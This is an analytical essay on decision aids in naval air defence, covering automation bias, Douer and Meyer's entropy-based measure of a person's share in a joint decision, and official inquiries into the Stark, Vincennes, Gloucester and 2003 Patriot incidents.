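| Aid's accuracy | Errors per 100 tracks, officer alone | Always following the aid | Checking every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 5 | 5.75 |
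| 70% | 20 | 30 | 9.5 |

When the aid is 95 per cent accurate, checking makes the result slightly worse because the officer rejects more correct advice than wrong advice. Checking starts to help when accuracy falls below about 94 per cent, and at 70 per cent it prevents two-thirds of the errors. Telling the officer that the aid is usually 95 per cent accurate would therefore encourage him to follow it, a mistake on a day when a fault had cut its accuracy to 70 per cent. A warning that the interrogator had stopped receiving replies would help him more.

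Checking also helps much less if the officer relies on the same faulty data as the aid. If he then catches only one wrong recommendation in five, the aid with 70 per cent accuracy leaves 27.5 errors per 100 tracks, compared with 30 if he had followed it without checking. A radar track from another ship or a pilot's voice on the radio is more useful than another look at the same display.

The calculation gives every mistake equal weight. A captain more worried about wrongful shots than about other mistakes could require checks only when the aid recommends firing and let it assign routine labels unchecked. This would keep most of the saving in workload and leave the limited time for checking recommendations that could kill someone by mistake if followed.

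Display design affects whether an officer can make those checks. Cummings and colleagues also describe preliminary work in which military personnel planned missile missions with either a detailed display or a graphical one that did more of the analysis. The users found that the detailed display caused too much work, but that the graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem. Removing detail to reduce workload may also remove the information a user needs to spot a wrong recommendation. The TADMUS designers dealt with this by keeping the evidence on a separate panel.

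### Advice from AI agents

More recent naval research has tested several AI programs working together. Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* reviews the Intelligent Ship project at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In the project's second phase, engineers connected a simulated ship to programs that made predictions or recommended actions. Military advisers operated the system and reported on its usability, their trust in it and their awareness of the situation. Their reports were useful for design, but the evaluation was qualitative, so it did not estimate how much faster or more accurate the advisers' decisions were.

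The programs sometimes recommended conflicting actions. For example, one might recommend turning the ship so that a weapon could reach its target, while another recommended a different course to avoid a collision. The project therefore developed an arbitrator, a program that resolves such conflicts. This saves the officer from comparing several plans in a few seconds, but it can also hide useful information. If one program classifies an aircraft as a threat and another does not, an officer who sees only the arbitrator's choice may not realise there is reason for doubt.

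In the project's third phase, researchers looked for "hot spots" in an air-defence scenario, points where the complexity or urgency of a decision puts pressure on the crew and the system. They proposed varying the level of automation according to the time available, the risk and the complexity. Tate and Cooke stress that operators must always know which decisions remain theirs. They also suggest that crews may need to work manually in peacetime to keep their awareness and learn the limits of the automation.

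Learned programs raise another reliability problem. Tate and Cooke note that ships rarely encounter high-threat situations, so there are few real examples to train a program on. The same shortage makes it hard to measure the program's accuracy in those situations. An aid could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary traffic while its accuracy during a missile attack, when the officer has the least time to check its output, remains uncertain.

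### From the simulator to the ship

Small samples make it hard to interpret findings of no difference. If researchers test eight teams with and without an aid, the average change must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the teams' changes for them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The TADMUS trial could easily have missed a moderate change in how often officers gave warnings, and the Dutch trial a moderate change in workload or trust.

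The participants also knew they were in an experiment. Nobody could die if they waited too long or fired at an airliner, so they may have chosen differently from a crew in danger. They expected something to happen within half an hour, whereas real crews can stand watch for weeks without a threat. In the pilot sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski saw signs that teams improved from one scenario to the next as they learned to use the equipment. Later studies reduced this problem by giving teams more practice and varying the order of the scenarios.

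The later TADMUS work used trained role-players, which made the pairs of officers easier to compare but removed some of the mistakes that a real support team would make. In the pilot sessions, some teams had passed information late or departed from standard reporting procedures. A display that works well with reliable support might help more aboard a ship with a weak team, because officers could find missing data themselves. It might also help less, if the team had entered the wrong data.

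An aid's rare mistakes are especially difficult to study. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice about one contact in 200, and each team judges 48 contacts over four scenarios. Eight teams would receive about two wrong recommendations in total, far too few to measure automation bias. Researchers would need about 83 teams to collect 20 wrong recommendations. They could instead make the aid wrong about one contact in five, but officers who saw it fail that often would probably trust it less than officers who had relied on it for months without a problem.

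## Measuring a person's share in a joint decision

The naval experiments recorded whether an aid made officers faster or more accurate, but not how much of each decision was still the officer's own. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate that share. They measure a person's causal responsibility by how much of the uncertainty about the whole system's actions remains once everything the automation did is known.

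### Uncertainty in bits

The calculation uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Learning that an event of probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits of information, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3.32 bits for one in ten and 0.152 bits for nine in ten. Entropy is the average over all the possible events, weighted by how often each one happens:

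H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a ship fires in one encounter out of ten, the entropy of "fire or hold" is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.469 bits. If it fires in half of them, the entropy is 1 bit. Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the person's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and machine carry out together, such as firing or holding fire. The Ys are the automation's measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), the probabilities it calculates for what the object might be (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The person's share is 0 if the Ys completely determine Z, and 1 if Z is independent of them.

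Douer and Meyer assume that the system is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics stay the same over time and that a long enough record will reveal them. They do not model time, and they assume that no noise or information loss occurs inside the combined system, so whatever the automation leaves unexplained must come from the person.

Their main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets on its own but involves an operator before it fires. For this case, they also assume that the person and the machine observe uncorrelated features of the target and use the same values for successes and mistakes. The person also knows how accurate the machine is and always picks the action with the highest expected value. Since the person makes the final decision, the formula simplifies to H(X | Y)/H(X), where Y is the machine's label and X is the person's choice.

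### An operator and an alarm

In a hypothetical case, half of all contacts are threats, and an alarm sounds for half of all contacts. The alarm is right nine times in ten, whether it sounds or stays silent. An operator who always follows it fires in half the encounters, so the entropy of the action is 1 bit. But once the alarm's output is known, no uncertainty about the action remains, so the operator's share in the decision is 0.

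A second operator goes against the alarm in one case in ten, equally often in each direction. Someone who knows the alarm's output still has 0.469 out of 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, so the operator's share is about 47 per cent. This is much larger than the 10 per cent of cases in which the operator changed the result, because it is hard to predict which cases those will be.

The formula does not account for why the operator departed or whether doing so was right. The table compares operators who treat the same alarm differently.

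| What the operator does | Correct decisions | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 90% | 0% |
| Departs in one case in ten, exactly when the alarm is wrong | 100% | 47% |
| Departs in one case in ten, at random | 82% | 47% |
| Departs in one case in ten, only when the alarm is right | 80% | 47% |
| Ignores the alarm and tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 10% | 0% |

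An operator who catches every false alarm gets the same score as one who departs from the alarm's output at random, and an operator who decides by coin toss gets the highest score. A better test of judgment is how much someone who already knows the alarm's output can learn about the real threat from the operator's choice. By that test, the operator who catches every error adds 0.469 bits and the random one adds nothing. But an analyst would need to know what each contact really was, and a ship's crew often never finds out.

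Douer and Meyer avoid the problem when they calculate the theoretical share, which they call optimal. They assume a rational operator who knows the alarm's accuracy and so has no reason to depart from it at random, which means that every departure reflects separate evidence. This is an improvement, but a high optimal share still doesn't mean good decisions. In their calculations, the person's share is 60 to 80 per cent when the person and the machine are both poor at telling targets from other objects, but only 40 to 60 per cent when both are good, because the machine's advice is then worth using. The problem can also return when an analyst calculates the share from what real people did, since they may not act rationally.

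### Students with a fallible aid

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, and the experimenters set each student's ability to tell the items apart by changing the overlap. A decision aid classified each item with a red or green light. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one. They made 100 judgments with each of two aids, the first 50 for practice.

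A strong aid classified 87 per cent of items correctly and a weak one 69 per cent. Strong and weak students had the same two levels of ability, set by the overlap in lengths. In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two aids that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set so heavily towards avoiding missed defects that it showed red in 80 per cent of trials and was right in only about half of those. The table gives the share that the model predicts, the average share calculated from the students' choices, and the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

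| Student | Aid | Predicted | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, warns too often | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer present as strong support for the model. The correlation mostly shows that the model puts the conditions in the right order. In a line fitted through the six pairs of averages, the measured share rises by only 0.58 points for each point the model predicts, so the model badly underestimates people's share in the decision when they should have contributed little.

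Weak students with a strong aid took on almost four times their predicted share, and the second experiment repeated the result. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overrating their own ability. The extra share made the decisions worse. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two overlapping groups, measured in standard deviations. The strong aid had a d′ of 2.3 on its own, but weak students using it achieved only 2.0, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. This is a milder form of the random operator's problem, because the students had some information when they went against the aid, but too little to justify doing so.

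Compared with the aid that matched the students' priorities, the aid that warned too often doubled their measured share from 43 to 85 per cent. It also halved the combined sensitivity from 2.0 to 1.0, which was no better than these students' unaided ability. A navy that wanted to show that its operators were in control could raise their measured share in a similar way, by setting its threat alarm to go off for almost everything, because the alarm would then be less useful to them.

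Within each experiment, the students' ratings rose and fell with their measured shares. But a rating of 2.5 out of 7 has no fixed equivalent as a percentage, so the experiments can't show whether people felt more responsible than the model predicts. Douer and Meyer standardised the averages before comparing them and found a close match in the first experiment. In the second, the standardised values were identical, but there were only two averages on each side, and standardising any two pairs of numbers that run in the same order makes them identical. The ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on what the students had contributed.

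Most of the students were young engineers, and they were told after each trial whether they had been right. An officer who accepts a machine's label for an airliner usually gets no such feedback, so he has less chance to learn how accurate he or the machine is. He may also have far more information than the length of a rectangle.

### When the machine knows more

Under the model's assumptions, the person's share falls below 20 per cent when the automation's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times the person's. Douer and Meyer repeat an example from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise a shot every time a light comes on. The operator is formally in the loop but adds nothing to the decision, because the light is their only information.

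A ship's officer is in much the same position if all the evidence on his screen comes from the track file that produced the recommendation. A better radar would lower his share in the decision further, even if it also gave him more time. His share rises when he has evidence the machine lacks, such as a pilot's voice on the radio.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. An alarm alerts the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty. Operators estimated that they correctly remembered which containers were full 90 per cent of the time, but the alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator's memory contradicts it, the alarm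 is right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check one that is really empty costs 750. When memory and alarm disagree, checking costs about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. The best policy is therefore to obey every alarm, which makes the operator's share in the decision 0. Douer and colleagues then described a costly false alarm to one person in each of five jobs. The operator thought that a colleague who obeyed it bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor and two managers held the colleague fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal.

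Whether the person's share is zero depends on the harm each mistake does as well as on the alarm's accuracy. With the same alarm and the same memory, checking would be worthwhile if a wrong flush were more than about 440 times as bad as a needless check. A captain might well consider killing a planeload of passengers that much worse than a short delay, at least while the aircraft is far away and slow. He would then check whenever his own evidence contradicted the alarm, and his share would no longer be zero. Against a supersonic missile, a delay may lose the ship, so there is again a case for obeying the alarm.

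### When the clock runs out

Douer and Meyer find that an operator can have the same share in the decision whether a weapon needs his approval to fire or fires unless he vetoes it. They note that this holds only if time is ignored. The difference matters on a ship because, if the operator runs out of time to respond, the first weapon holds fire and the second fires.

Suppose that the officer with the invented alarm has time to judge only half of the contacts, and that he goes against the alarm in one in ten of those, as before. When time runs out on the other half, a system that needs his approval holds fire, and one that gives him a veto does what the alarm indicates.

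| Arrangement | Officer's share by the formula | Share if running out of time counts as part of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only with approval | 79% | 29% |
| Fires unless vetoed | 29% | 23% |

When approval is required, the formula gives the overloaded officer a share of 79 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when he had time for every contact, even though he exercised less judgment. His failure to respond blocks half of the shots that the alarm calls for, and because the alarm does not predict which half, the formula attributes that uncertainty to him. A navy could therefore mistake his lack of time for human control over firing. An analyst can correct most of this error by recording when time ran out and treating it as one of the machine's variables. The share then correctly drops below 47 per cent in both arrangements.

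### One shot instead of an average

Entropy describes what happens over many cases, so the original measure does not apply to a single disputed shot. Douer and Meyer therefore added two measures for single events in which the person made the final choice (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023).

The first measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. An analyst calculates the probability that the object was a real signal in three ways: from the machine's output alone, from the person's own observation alone, and from both combined. The person's share is

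D(combined, machine alone) / [D(combined, machine alone) + D(combined, person alone)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure that runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with nothing in common. In their example one object in five is a real signal. The machine reports a signal, which on its own makes the probability 72 per cent, but the person has seen something that on its own makes it 1 per cent. Together the two give 8 per cent. That is much closer to the person's figure than to the machine's, so the person supplied nearly four-fifths of the information, despite being the less sensitive detector of the two.

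The second measure asks how reasonable the action was, given what the person could know. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one:

reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action) / e^(value of best action)

In the example, dismissing the signal has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4, so dismissing it scores 1 and accepting it scores almost 0. Although the object turns out to be a real signal, dismissing it was still fully reasonable, because someone who dismissed it on the same evidence would be wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

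This partly separates wise departures from random ones. An officer who rejects strong evidence on a whim scores close to 0, but one whose whim happens to match the evidence scores 1. The score also depends on the units. If the analyst divided every value in the example by 100, the person's preferences would be the same, but accepting the signal would score 0.85 instead of 0. An investigator could therefore make a bad decision look reasonable by changing the scale. Comparing the expected values is sounder than using the score, but it still requires someone to judge how bad a wrongful shot is.

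Examining a single event can also reveal evidence that an average leaves out. In the factory example, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the false alarm, and a full one lasts about four hours. He would have known at once that the alarm was wrong, but he was out of the room. The operator's average share was zero, even though the supervisor had the information to prevent the mistake.

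### Why a small share is not an excuse

By this measure, an operator who approves every recommendation has a share of 0, even if the weapon cannot fire without his approval. An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern would give that operator a responsibility of 1. It scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's act to make the difference. When the weapon needs the operator's approval, nothing else has to change, so N is 0. Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for designing systems because it deals with one known set of actions, but that is an advantage when asking who could have prevented a particular shot.

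The formula also counts everything built into the automation as part of the machine's share, including human decisions. A captain who writes a firing rule, switches it on and watches it work has a share of 0 during the engagement, even though the ship fires at exactly what he told it to. His responsibility comes from his earlier decision. The same is true of the engineers who set an alarm's threshold.

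A person can be legally responsible because of a duty, as a US Navy captain is, whatever their causal share. A court also cannot simply compare the share with its standard of proof. Douer and Meyer explain that a civil claimant normally has to show that a cause is more probable than not, but a share of 47 per cent does not mean a 47 per cent probability that the officer caused the shot. The share is more like the contribution that courts assess under comparative negligence when they divide damages between parties. Douer and Meyer suggest using it as one of several aids to an inquiry.

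Outsiders may blame the person even if the person's share in the decision is small. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that he had become less able to avoid the crash. Blame can also depend on factors that the share doesn't measure. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies with 628 participants, who assigned blame for breaking norms, whether a human or a machine broke them.

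An officer who follows the machine every time has a share of 0, whether he has two seconds and no other source of information or two minutes and a working radio he never bothers to use. To distinguish these cases, an investigator has to establish how long the officer had, what evidence was available and what his orders required him to check.

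## Inquiries into ships that fired or held fire, 1987 to 2003

After a crew fires wrongly or fails to fire, an official inquiry can compare recorded data with the crew's testimony to establish how long an officer had to decide and what evidence was available. US inquiries did this for the frigate Stark, which failed to fire at an aircraft that attacked it, and for the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an airliner. Much less information is public about the British destroyer Gloucester, whose crew correctly shot down a missile. When land-based Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, the error began with the system misclassifying the aircraft.

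| Case | What the system recorded | What the crew believed | Mode | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | An Iraqi military aircraft that turned towards the ship | It would fly past | Close-in gun in stand-by | The tactical action officer waited, and nobody ordered a shot |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil IFF reply | A descending Iranian fighter | Manual firing | The captain, with his superior's agreement |
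| Gloucester, 1991 | A contact that resembled a returning American jet | A missile | Manual firing | The ship's officers |
| Patriot, 2003 | Missiles that were really friendly aircraft | The machine was right | Usually automatic | Operators with about 15 seconds to veto |

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

During the Iran-Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Persian Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. One fired two Exocet missiles at Stark, which was patrolling in international waters, and killed 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report. Most times in his chronology are accurate only to about a minute, because the investigators had to reconcile records from different ships.

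| Local time | The aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Flying south, tracked by other US forces | The captain tells the tactical action officer to watch it closely |
| 20:57 | Still approaching | The captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:01 | Appears on Stark's own radar | An operator begins to track it |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles (80 km) away | The operator asks to send a radio warning; the tactical action officer answers, "No, wait" |
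| 21:05 | Turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The tactical action officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders warnings |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | An operator warns the aircraft twice; a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | About 10 nautical miles away | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

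Much of the equipment that could have shortened Stark's reaction time was broken, unattended or in standby. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar was out of order, so an operator followed the aircraft by hand. One fire control radar stayed in standby, and the other locked on to the aircraft only seconds before the first missile hit.

Stark's Phalanx close-in gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, and nobody had taken his place. The gun had sometimes failed a test because of a wrongly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. They mistakenly believed they could test-fire it only in approved gunnery areas. The ship also held its course during the attack instead of turning to give its weapons a clear field of fire. In automatic mode, the gun would not have needed an operator at the last moment, but the wiring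 fault or the ship's structure might still have prevented a hit.

The tactical action officer thought the aircraft would pass at least 11 nautical miles away, though an operator said he had warned the officer that it would come within 4. The crew prepared to collect data for the report they would have to submit afterwards. They knew this type of aircraft could fire Exocets from about 38 nautical miles. Their orders did not require them to wait to be fired on, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

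Nobody told the captain that Stark's own radar had found the aircraft. The executive officer, the second-in-command, came into the operations room on other business about five minutes before the attack and did not ask what was happening. When the tactical action officer finally sent someone to the weapons console, the executive officer was sitting in its chair. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the message did not reach the tactical action officer.

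A sailor needed about 45 seconds to arm the decoy launchers and finished only seconds before the first hit. Had the tactical action officer noticed the turn a minute sooner, the decoys could have been ready about a minute before the hit, which might have helped. A working automatic tracker might have made the turn easier to notice, but someone would still have had to be watching.

The Stark's crew had six minutes between the request to send a warning and the first hit. Faster computers would not have filled the empty seat at the gun or armed the decoys. The Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. The time available supports his conclusion, though the gun's wiring fault makes it less certain that every weapon would have worked.

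### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

After the attack on Stark, US commanders revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats under these rules when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the operations room.

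The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry. His team built its timeline from the ship's data tapes, which recorded tracks second by second, and from logs and testimony, so the times of some events are approximate.

| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | In the operations room |
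|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | First detection at 47 nautical miles, with a civil IFF reply | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 ft | An officer says it may be an airliner; the ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 nautical miles |
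| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles, about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire and the crew illuminates the aircraft with radar |
| 06:53 | 16 nautical miles, 11,230 ft | Reports of a descent reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 nautical miles, over 12,000 ft | The captain has given the order to fire |
| Later in 06:54 | 10 nautical miles, 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
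| About 20 seconds later | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 ft | The missile hits the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard |

The time from detection to interception was 7 minutes and 8 seconds. People, not the system, decided to fire. One operator pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned the key. The task force commander had agreed to the engagement and told the ship to warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link to check the aircraft's identity. One of the two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in effect.

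### The military IFF reply

Flight 655 sent only a civil code. The identification supervisor saw the military code on a separate IFF box, which received replies from an area he selected. He selected the area around Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The box did not automatically move the area to follow the airliner.

Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground. The air that morning contained layers that can bend radio waves along the surface and carry them much further than usual. The main combat system never attached a military code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor announced an F-14 and another operator labelled the track as an F-14 on the large screens.

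Fogarty also suggested that operators might have confused the code with one from a second aircraft. That aircraft took off at about the time the ship fired its missiles, so it cannot explain an F-14 report made nearly four minutes earlier, though it might explain some of what the crew remembered afterwards.

Neither the civil transponder reply nor the airline schedule settled whether the track was an airliner. The supervisor checked the schedule when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late.

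The crew also treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. Snopes notes that they did not call on the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot was most likely to answer. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the crew had used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent Iranian F-14. Fogarty's transcripts only partly support this. Some warnings on the military frequency did address a fighter, but those on the civil distress frequency addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor that frequency, in which case more time would not have produced an answer. He also thought the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant.

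### The changed track number

The ship first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, and the track's number later became 4131. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected 4474 again, but the data under that number now belonged to a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 ft and 448 knots. Anyone who asked about the old number then could have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

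Fogarty ruled out a data-link fault in which two aircraft had the same number at the same time, but a person could still have used the old number by mistake. The crew reported afterwards that the target had been flying at 445 knots, which is closer to the distant aircraft's speed than to the airliner's 380 knots. But they also gave a height of 7,800 ft, which matches neither aircraft before the missiles hit. The tapes did not record what the captain and his main advisers selected on their displays, so the inquiry could not establish whether they had looked up the wrong track.

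### The recorded climb and the reported descent

The airliner climbed continuously until the missile hit it. Several members of the crew remembered the opposite.

| Range (nautical miles) | Recorded height | Heights that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 12 | Over 12,000 ft | 7,800 ft and descending |
| 10 | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and descending; 7,800 ft |

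The figure of 7,800 ft probably came from a real reading. The tapes show the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Some operators may have remembered the number correctly but thought they had seen it earlier. But this cannot explain why the captain received reports of a descent before he fired.

These reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the officers. Fogarty suggested that he might have called out only the range while others heard it as height, or that he might have swapped the two numbers. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that the reported descent was 1,000 ft per mile. That rate fits the first explanation well, because a listener who mistakes range for height would hear an aircraft closing from 11 to 10 to 9 miles as falling 1,000 ft each mile. The coordinator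 also recalled a height of 10,000 ft at a range of 10 miles.

### Human error or a poor display?

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Doctors who advised the inquiry thought that stress had contributed. They described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reshape new information to fit that expectation. Crist also blamed the captain's air-warfare adviser for repeating the report of a descent without checking the readout in front of him.

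The ship's organisation made that check less likely. The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced officer in the usual post. The officer beside him also had to report the air and surface situation to the task force by radio, which gave him less time to assess the aircraft himself. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that examined such organisational factors as an alternative to the focus on stress.

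Others blame the display. The four large screens used by the captain and his advisers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its height in real time, so an officer had to read that from a small console display. The large screens also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the airway was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was well inside the airway, a little over 3 nautical miles from the centre, but the captain took its distance from the line as a sign that it might not be an airliner.

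Crist was right that the adviser could have checked, because the height readout could have revealed the mistake. One look would have shown that a reported height of 7,800 ft was wrong. A report that said only "descending" would have taken two looks to check. The airliner climbed about 40 ft a second as it closed from 15 to 10 nautical miles, so a second look ten seconds later would have shown it about 400 ft higher.

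The captain was using his screen to fight the gunboats, and nothing on it contradicted the report that the aircraft was descending. An upward arrow beside the track might have made him question it. Fogarty recommended giving crews the option to display height on the large screens. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also suggested showing whether a contact was ascending or descending.

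Operators reported a descent even though they had the correct height in front of them. Human error explains this false report better than the display does, though the display helps explain why the captain did not catch it. The layout of the coordinator's readout may also have contributed if he mixed up range and height, but the inquiry did not establish this.

Two crew members of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, recalled recognising a flight that regularly carried pilgrims. Sides's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, past flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He could therefore hold fire without determining whether it was an airliner. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for Sides and his crew was not in a gun battle.

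A more precise speed reading would not have helped much. The Airbus was flying at about 383 knots, only a little above the 350 to 370 knots that Fogarty gives for a normal climb, and within the 350 to 400 knots at which Iranian F-14s typically patrolled. Height was more useful, because a steady climb is less consistent with an attack, although it does not rule one out.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of the airliner's descent mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 ft and 9 miles could still descend and attack. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had already labelled it an assumed enemy and the captain would still have needed enough evidence to overturn that label.

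### How much time the captain had

Officials gave different figures for the captain's decision time. Crowe put it at less than five minutes from when he learned of the potential threat, and Fogarty at about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Crist counted less than a minute, starting when the aircraft came within about 10 miles. Crist's figure leaves out the earlier period in which the captain could have asked for checks.

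The captain had already gained some time by holding fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. The aircraft took about a minute and a half to reach 10 nautical miles, when the ship fired its first missile. In that time, he received the false reports that the aircraft was descending, which strengthened the case for firing. Waiting could help him only if the new information was more reliable than what he already had.

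The aircraft had just taken off, so Aegis could hardly have detected it sooner. Crowe acknowledged that Aegis could not give the captain more time to decide so close to an airport. If the captain had waited another minute to fire, the aircraft would have come within about 4 nautical miles, much closer than he thought safe. But the crew did have time to read the aircraft's altitude, which took only seconds.

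Fogarty wrote that US naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". The Vincennes crew could track and hit the aircraft long before they had enough evidence to identify it.

### HMS Gloucester, 25 February 1991

Gloucester was protecting the US battleship Missouri off Kuwait when Iraqi forces launched a Silkworm missile towards the ships at about 5 a.m. Returning American jets flew similar routes at similar speeds, so they could look much the same as a missile on radar. Commander John Tighe of the Royal Navy told journalists that Gloucester fired two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the attack, and that one hit directly. His account comes from an Associated Press report reproduced on Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog. Hampshire Prints, a print seller's blog and a weak source, gives a time of 89 seconds,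 possibly measured to the interception.

Air University's *Death of the 42s* explains that the radars on the ship's class of destroyer had been designed to track high-flying Soviet bombers, not low-flying missiles.

Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who recognised the missile, at first thought it had accelerated after leaving the coast, but recordings did not show this. The psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed him, suggested that because the missile flew lower than the jets, echoes from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared further from the coast. Riley may have noticed this difference without being able to say what it was.

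The blog Hampshire Prints instead credits experience. Gloucester had worked in the Gulf on and off since 1987, and the blog argues that the ship's operations room crew had learned what normal traffic looked like. This fits Klein's explanation, since an officer can notice an unusual first appearance only if he knows the usual one. But sailors change ships, so four years of deployments do not mean that the people on watch had four years of experience there.

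The officer may also have guessed right. If a jet and a missile had been equally likely, a guess would have been correct half the time. An interview after a success cannot rule this out, because the officer already knows he was right. Researchers could test Klein's explanation by showing experienced officers recorded tracks of jets and missiles, and hiding where some of the tracks first appeared. If the officers did worse without that clue, the explanation would be much stronger.

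More time would have let the crew measure the contact's height or ask American controllers about returning jets, but they had little to spare. The wreckage fell about 700 yards from Missouri, which a Silkworm covers in two or three seconds. According to the caption to a painting of the attack, also reproduced on the blog, however, flares and chaff had confused the missile's guidance, and the missile passed close behind Missouri before Gloucester shot it down. In that case Missouri might have survived without the shot, though the crew could not have counted on it.

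### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had misunderstood or overlooked correct data, the Patriot operators started with a wrong classification from the system.

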